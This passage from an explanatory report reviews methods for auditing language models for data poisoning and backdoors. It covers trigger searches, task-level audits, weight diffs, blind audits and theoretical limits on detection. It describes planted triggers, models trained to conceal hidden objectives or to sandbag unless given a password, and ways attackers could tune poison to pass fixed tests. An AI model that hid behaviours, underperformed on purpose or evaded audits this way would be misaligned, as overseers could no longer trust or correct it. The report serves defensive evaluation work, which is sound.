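In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor can find a trigger when the harmful behaviour is known. Their auditor has the model's parameters but no training data or reference model. They planted backdoors in six models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 poisoned models. Depending on the backdoor, a model answered harmful requests it would normally refuse, labelled harmful requests as safe, wrote in a strongly negative tone, or disparaged a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, and various phrases for Joe Biden.

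The most successful method was a token look-up. It adds each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour follows. This takes 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and ranked in the top three in 17.

The 50% result measures how often a trigger stands out once someone tries it in the right place, not the chance of finding an unknown backdoor. The researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. For a one-token trigger, an auditor could meet both conditions by trying the whole vocabulary at both ends of the prompt. A longer phrase would have to be on the list already.

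Some of the misses probably involve backdoors that barely worked. The strongest negative-tone attack on the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded on only 8% of triggered prompts. In other cases, random tokens had as much effect as the trigger. On one Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates switched the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant very little. In another attack on the same base model, the trigger ranked 345th.

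Hughes and colleagues also tried gradient-based searches, which need the model's parameters. These start with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swap tokens, using the model's gradients to predict which swaps will make the harmful behaviour more likely. None of the three versions they tried recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Any string that produces the harmful behaviour satisfies the search, and many such strings are apparently easier to find than the trigger.

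To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes to the input affect the link between the model's parameters and its normal behaviour, such as refusing. They call this quantity σ₁ and calculate, for each candidate c,

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c/σ₁ without c

A trigger seems to bypass the normal refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's methods section gives the cut-off as 0.70, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

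A Llama model trained on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. This could make searches easier, because an auditor who tried the names of a few prominent politicians could have found the backdoor without guessing Biden's.

### Whether a shift in truthfulness can serve as a warning

Hughes and colleagues also ran four standard benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande (a common-sense test) and TruthfulQA. They compared each poisoned model with one fine-tuned on the same kinds of data without the poison. Average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's, but TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10%. If these figures are percentage points, a 10-point shift on TruthfulQA alone would change the four-test average by only 2.5 points.

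Backdoors that stopped the model from refusing requests lowered TruthfulQA scores, while those that made it negative about a subject or a person raised them. Perhaps a model trained to be negative is also more likely to reject popular misconceptions, though the study doesn't test this. Evaluators who check only for lower scores would therefore miss some kinds of poisoning, so they would need to investigate unexpected gains too.

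TruthfulQA takes little compute to run, and if its score shifts while the other three tests stay steady, that is unusual enough to justify a closer look. But measuring the shift requires a clean model with matching fine-tuning, which the study assumes its auditor doesn't have. Without one, an evaluator can't separate the effect of poison from the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which was large in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment.

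The study also doesn't report how often harmless fine-tuning shifts TruthfulQA scores by a similar amount, so nobody can yet set an alarm threshold with a known false alarm rate. Most of its models were trained on data that was 10% poison, and smaller doses may have less effect. The 10% shift in TruthfulQA was the largest, and typical shifts were smaller. A steady TruthfulQA score is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean.

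Hughes and colleagues also suggest that a model unusually easy to jailbreak may have been tampered with. Two mid-sized models with their strongest refusal backdoors still let through 23% and 45% of harmful requests without the trigger. A developer would have good reason not to release such a model, whatever the cause.

### Finding a poisoned task

The audit method in *Localize-and-Detect* tests for task-level poison. The auditor needs to query both the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from, and to see the probabilities of at least the five most likely next tokens. The auditor also needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. Sun and colleagues used 141 writing tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

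The first stage finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. For each prompt, the base model writes a continuation of up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and the method compares their predictions at each position. If p is the suspect model's distribution over the next token, q is the base model's, and m is the average of the two, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

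½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For each task, the method averages this divergence over all positions and prompts, then passes the three tasks with the highest averages to the next stage.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes predictions too, so the second stage looks for planted content. It collects 90 responses per task from each model and flags the suspect model if a string of up to six words appears in at least 60% of its responses but never in the base model's. For example, one poisoned model mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its poems, and the base model never did.

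Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and between 10 and 50 poisoned ones. It identified the right task for 56 of them and the wrong task for one. It also identified the right task for 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen2.5-7B models. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

The method does much better on strong attacks. Among the 53 Llama models with an attack success rate of at least 60%, it identified the right task for 45. Weaker attacks mostly fall below the threshold, so the method would probably miss a model that inserted the planted content into 40% of its poems. It detected a few weak attacks through unintended side effects. One attack was meant to make a model mention countries in Central America, but the model also used the word "shiny" in 74% of its poems, having learned it from three of the ten poisoned examples.

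Shortlisting tasks prevents many false alarms. When Sun and colleagues skipped this step and searched all 141 tasks, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and took about 31 times as much computing time. Most ordinary fine-tuning makes some phrase more common somewhere, and a wide enough search will find it. The normal audit flagged one clean model, which had learned to write "make sure" in its dialogue summaries.

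The shortlist can also cause the audit to fail. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with ordinary examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. Other tasks then displaced the poisoned one from the top three, and the audit named the right task for at most two models, down from eight. Shortlisting ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight but took over three times as much computing time. A commercial model may have trained on far more than 100 kinds of task, so an auditor would probably need an even longer shortlist.

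The audit's results also depend on its list of tasks and its prompts. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Rewording the instructions reduced correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks worked less often with the new wording.

The method's most serious limitation is that it searches for repeated words. It is well suited to finding a planted name or year, but a model can flatter a company without repeating a phrase. The method also works less well when the base model already uses the planted word often. Three successful attacks made models mention "Birds" in their poems, and the audit missed two of them because the base model wrote about birds too.

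### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has the parameters of both models can compare them directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several ways of turning the difference into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, for instance, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

One approach compares parameters. The parameters of a language model form large matrices, some of which add information to the internal state that the model passes from layer to layer. For each of these, the method subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect's and splits the difference, ΔW, into separate parts:

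ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern of activity inside the model, u is what the changed parameters add to the internal state when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The method keeps the four strongest parts and uses a "lens" to translate each u into words. The lens is a matrix, estimated from the base model, that approximates how an internal change would affect the final output.

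Other approaches run both models on ordinary text. One averages the differences in their internal activity and translates the result into words. Another uses only their output, counting which tokens the suspect model has become more likely to produce.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, training one of them in two ways. They also made a version of each that behaved like the base model on prompts without the trigger, which gave 12 settings. The best parameter comparison ranked a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of the 12.

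The researchers chose the target words in advance and looked up their ranks, so the 92% figure is not a detection rate. An auditor couldn't look up the target words this way and would have to read the lists and decide which unusual words, if any, pointed to a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the score as a way to compare methods and don't report a false alarm rate.

For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections also appeared in these harmless controls, so the lists need careful reading. In one case, the method found the trigger phrase only because the model had seen it often in training. The control had seen it just as often without learning any bad behaviour.

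Sun and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used internal activity to look for poisoned tasks. Comparing the suspect with the base model put the right task in the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 Llama models, depending on the type of activity, while their output-based method found 73. When they added clean fine-tuned models to the internal comparison, it succeeded for all 108. But in a further test with three pairs of models, the best internal signal ranked the task first even when the model had learned it from clean examples, so the signal reflected what the model had trained on, whether or not that training was harmful.

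No comparison worked in every case. Comparisons of output and internal activity missed the backdoor when the backdoored model behaved like the base model on ordinary text. Parameter comparisons could still find those backdoors, but they missed changes in parts of the model they didn't examine. An auditor with access to both models therefore has good reason to run both kinds of comparison.

### Checking a classifier's explanations

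Another approach is to wait until the trigger appears in use. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that classify text and briefly explain each decision. Suppose a reviewer writes that a film's plot drags and its acting is wooden, but a hidden trigger makes the model label the review positive. The model might explain that the reviewer found the film delightful, although nothing in the review supports this.

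The auditor needs only to query the classifier and to have some clean examples, 256 in this study. The method gives each explanation a drift score,

1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that also appear in the input. G₂ measures how closely the explanation's wording matches the most similar clause of the input. The auditor calculates the scores for the clean examples, sets a threshold that about 5% of them exceed, and sends any new input above it for review. Each category has its own threshold.

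Liu and Zou tested two 7-billion-parameter models on five datasets with four kinds of backdoor. Before screening, at least 98.7% of triggered inputs received the attacker's label. After screening, fewer than 2% got through with that label in 37 of the 40 combinations. The worst result was 50.3%, for one backdoor in a Qwen model that sorted news articles by topic. The screen easily caught the same kind of backdoor in the other model. It flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

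A 3.7% false-positive rate would still produce many false alarms if triggers are rare. If ten of a day's 10,000 messages contained triggers, about 370 harmless messages would be flagged. A service that already employs moderators might be able to review these, but blocking them automatically would not be practical.

The method also assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the explanations. In a separate test with news articles, Liu and Zou poisoned both the explanations and the labels. Even with a 10% false-alarm rate allowed, the screen missed between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs. A more compute-intensive version prompts the model to quote its evidence, then checks whether the quoted text alone leads to the same label. It still missed between 46% and 63%. Both versions need a fixed set of categories, so neither can be used on a summariser or a chatbot.

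### Results side by side

The methods' success rates come from different models, poisons and units of measurement, so they don't form a ranking.

| Method | Access needed | Kind of poison found | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Suspect model's files | Backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase | 36 of 41 fixed-sentence and 5 of 6 insecure-code models in the original study; 2 of 4 trigger and 0 of 18 task-level models in a later one | 0 of 13 clean models |
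| Token look-up | Ability to run the suspect model, a known harmful behaviour, a list containing the trigger | Backdoors whose trigger is on the list | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | Not reported as a rate |
| Gradient search | Suspect model's parameters and a known harmful behaviour | None; it found jailbreaks | No triggers recovered | Not reported |
| Localize-and-Detect | Output probabilities from the suspect and base models, a list containing the task | Task-level poison with repeated wording | Right task named for 56 of 108 Llama and 61 of 108 Qwen models | 1 of 30 clean models |
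| Comparison of parameters | Parameters of the suspect and base models | Backdoors added by fine-tuning | Not measured; a telling word ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Not measured |
| Explanation check | Labels and explanations from the suspect classifier, 256 clean examples | Backdoors in classifiers, one input at a time | Under 2% of triggered inputs got through in 37 of 40 settings | At most 3.7% of clean inputs |

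## How to test the test, and what a clean result proves

An evaluator who searches a model for poison and finds nothing needs to know how often the search would have missed it. The evaluator can find out by running the same search on models that someone else has either poisoned or left clean, without being told which are which. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, then gives the chance that a model that passed is poisoned anyway.

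### Planting faults and hiding the answers

Suppose the newspaper wants to grade a test for poisoned summarisers. One team trains 20 summarisers on ordinary articles plus poison that teaches them to flatter a company, and another 20 on the same articles without the poison. It gives all 40 to a second team in random order, without saying which are poisoned. The second team's test flags 12 of the poisoned models and one of the clean ones, so its detection rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 5%.

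Testers who know that a model is poisoned may search it for longer and read more into odd answers. People who build a test can also unintentionally tune it to the models they practise on. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, guarded against such tuning in TrojAI, its programme on backdoor detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes testing detectors on data that the organisers kept from the competing teams.

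The first team must also confirm that each planted fault exists. If training had failed to make five of the 20 summarisers flatter anyone, a test that correctly passed those five would be marked as having missed them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism, researchers' usual name for a model with a planted fault, should reliably show the fault and otherwise stay as capable as the model it came from. If poisoning also made the summarisers clumsy, a test could score well just by detecting clumsiness.

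Clean models need similar care because they have flaws of their own. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural trojans", false shortcuts such as always linking cows with grass, which someone could exploit much like a planted trigger. A test that flags such a model has found a real weakness, but its result is graded as a false alarm.

### Blind audits by people

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers earn rewards, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different levels of access to the model then tried to identify the objective in a blind audit, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questions to the model never revealed the objective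 under realistic conditions, while methods that examined its internal activity could.

Three successes in four attempts give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 99%. All the teams were also looking for the same fault. The exercise gives no false alarm rate, because it included no harmless decoys.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities by scoring below their true level, unless the prompt contained a password. Sandbagging counted only if the password raised the score on at least one test by at least 10 points. A harmless model could score no more than five points below the model it came from. The team could also give any model a distracting habit, such as overusing double negatives.

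A second team had 240 person-hours, in two phases, to decide which models were sandbagging. It could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones, partly because the distracting habits made harmless models look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Audits by an AI agent

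Audits by people are slow, and the same people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its planted behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is right.

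The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied openings and the target model continues them as plain text. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only query it. But some faults are much harder to find by querying. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits, which rely on queries alone, mostly failed to expose a narrow secret loyalty.

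The *AuditBench* percentages measure how often an agent identifies a planted behaviour. Every model in the set has one, and the agent is told to identify it. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The percentages are therefore not detection rates, and they don't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

### What a pass is worth

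Let p be the probability, before any test, that a model is poisoned. Let d be the test's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. A poisoned model passes with probability 1 − d and a clean one with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is poisoned even though it passed is

p(1 − d)/(p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 5% of the summarisers on the market are poisoned, and the newspaper uses its test with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Among 2,000 models, it should expect these results:

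| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |

Of the 1,845 models that pass, 40 are poisoned, or about 2.2%, compared with 5% of all models tested. A pass therefore cuts the chance of poisoning by a little more than half. A flag is far from proof of poisoning, since only 60 of the 155 flagged models, or 39%, are poisoned.

If narrow poison leaves benchmark scores unchanged, a benchmark flags poisoned and clean models equally often. Then d equals f, the terms 1 − d and 1 − f cancel, and the formula gives p, so the chance of poisoning stays at 5% however well the model scores.

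The newspaper's 60% detection rate is an estimate from 20 poisoned models. Those results are compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 78%. The chance that a model that passes is poisoned would be 3.3% at the low end of that range and 1.2% at the high end.

A second test helps only if it can find poison that the first one misses. If two tests had the same rates and made independent errors, a model that passed both would have a 0.9% chance of being poisoned. But if both tests used the same list of companies, both would miss poison that favoured a company not on the list, and passing the second test would add little evidence that the model was clean.

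### Why measured rates may not carry over to a real attack

A detection rate describes how well a test finds poison like that already planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on how they planted a behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, while the hardest had learned from example conversations and had been trained more effectively not to confess.

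If these were detection rates and the false alarm rate were 5%, a pass would lower a 5% chance of poisoning to 2.6% for the easiest group but only to 4.1% for the hardest. An evaluator who doesn't know how an attacker worked can't tell which figure to use.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues added theirs by narrow fine-tuning, which they warn changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that emerged more gradually in training might leave a more diffuse trace. Planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues let one team train models directly to fool the other. A malicious developer could realistically do that, but someone who only contributes data has far less control over training.

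An attacker can try out poison on a public test before releasing the poison, as with a public benchmark. Suppose the newspaper's test always gives the same verdict on the same model, and an attacker privately trains five versions of a poisoned summariser. If each version has an independent 60% chance of being flagged, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one passes, and the attacker will release one that does. The newspaper's trial with planted poison would still show a 60% detection rate.

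Evaluators can partly check for these problems by trying a test on faults that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their test trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but adjusts only a small share of the trainable parameters. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more easily. One Qwen model was known to claim falsely, on rare prompts, that it had run code. With 5% of the parameters adjusted, it showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached with all of them adjusted. Two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model stayed at zero. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

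### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Planted-poison trials measure how well existing tests work, but a better test might find what those tests miss. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors would evade any practical test. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few unimportant digits.

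One version of this backdoor can be added to any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can verify. An auditor who can only query the classifier has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and it doesn't cover an auditor who can inspect the classifier's parameters.

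Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for random Fourier features, a method that builds a simple model partly from random numbers. The company follows the training method faithfully on the bank's data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can then tell the model from a clean one, even with all its parameters and training data. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar result holds for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

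In both cases the attacker is the trainer, who controls the model or the random numbers used to make it, while someone who poisons data controls only some of the training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from data poisoning would probably not meet their strict standard of undetectability, because statistical methods for finding them already exist. Their proof for full inspection also doesn't cover the deep networks behind chatbots.

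### Checking each input as it arrives

A defender who can't judge a whole model may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a classifier f and a distribution of inputs.
2. One input, drawn at random from that distribution, becomes the trigger.
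3. The attacker builds a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, and must decide which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored classifiers could be symmetric, and the defender would have no basis for calling one of them corrupted rather than the other.

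A defender with unlimited computing power can use the classifier's own answers against it. The defender collects its answers on a modest random sample of inputs and predicts from them what it should answer on the suspicious input. Since the backdoor changes few answers, the sample will usually contain no corrupted ones. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the classifier's actual answer. The best achievable chance of winning is roughly

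1 − cVε

where c is a constant and V is the VC dimension, the measure of a model class's flexibility that also appears in Manoj and Blum's theorem. If the formula gives less than 50%, the defender can do as well by guessing. The defence therefore works when the backdoor affects much less than 1/V of inputs. Rarity hides a backdoor from random testing, but here it helps the defender.

Christiano and colleagues show that, with limited computing power, an efficient defence exists for every class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. They also show that, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence works for all circuits of polynomial size, a very broad class of programs. An attacker who can choose any program in that class can therefore hide a backdoor in it, though ordinary training wouldn't necessarily produce such a program.

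### What the theory leaves open about ordinary poisoning

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor only if training learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples of that rule could run the same training and learn it too. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant the backdoor by poisoning.

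Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models followed it on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but not learned the rule.

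The result is of limited help to an evaluator because it requires a representative set of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar model has no such set. The proof is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. None of the results here shows that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable or guarantees that an evaluator can find it.

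### What developers and officials do

Developers of the most advanced models audit them for unwanted behaviour before release. According to Kane and colleagues, these audits typically involve prompting the model and observing its responses.

Reese and colleagues, whose test teams included one from NIST, call large language models an unsolved security problem. They say the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible. Even a defender who finds a backdoor can't be certain of removing it completely. They advise organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filtering during use and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough.

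### What records of data origin can add

Records of where training data came from can lower the probability of poisoning before anyone runs a test. Suppose the newspaper's supplier can show who wrote each of its 50,000 training examples and that nobody has altered them since. If this lowers the chance of poisoning from 5% to 1%, a pass on the newspaper's test then lowers it to about 0.4%.

Records can also narrow a search. If they show that 100 examples came from a contractor nobody can vouch for, an evaluator can read those examples and test the model on the companies they mention. The supplier can also retrain the model without those examples, which provides a clean reference if the rest of the data is sound.

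A record of where training data came from can be accurate even if the data is poisoned. A digital fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since someone stored it, but not that its contents were true. If an attacker posts false text on a public page before a developer collects it, the record will correctly name that page as the source. Many buyers also can't see the training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on testing finished models.

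When the data is available, a language model can help read it. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate 100 random training conversations from each of several datasets for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These samples are very small, but in both cases about 2% of the clean conversations got the top rating. At that rate, screening the newspaper's 50,000 examples would flag about 1,000 clean ones. Even if the screen also caught all 100 poisoned examples, only about one flagged example in 11 would be poisoned.

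Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated poison could evade this kind of screening. The creative texts that Cho and colleagues used to transmit stereotypes would probably pass it, but an evaluator with a record of which model wrote them could test that model too.
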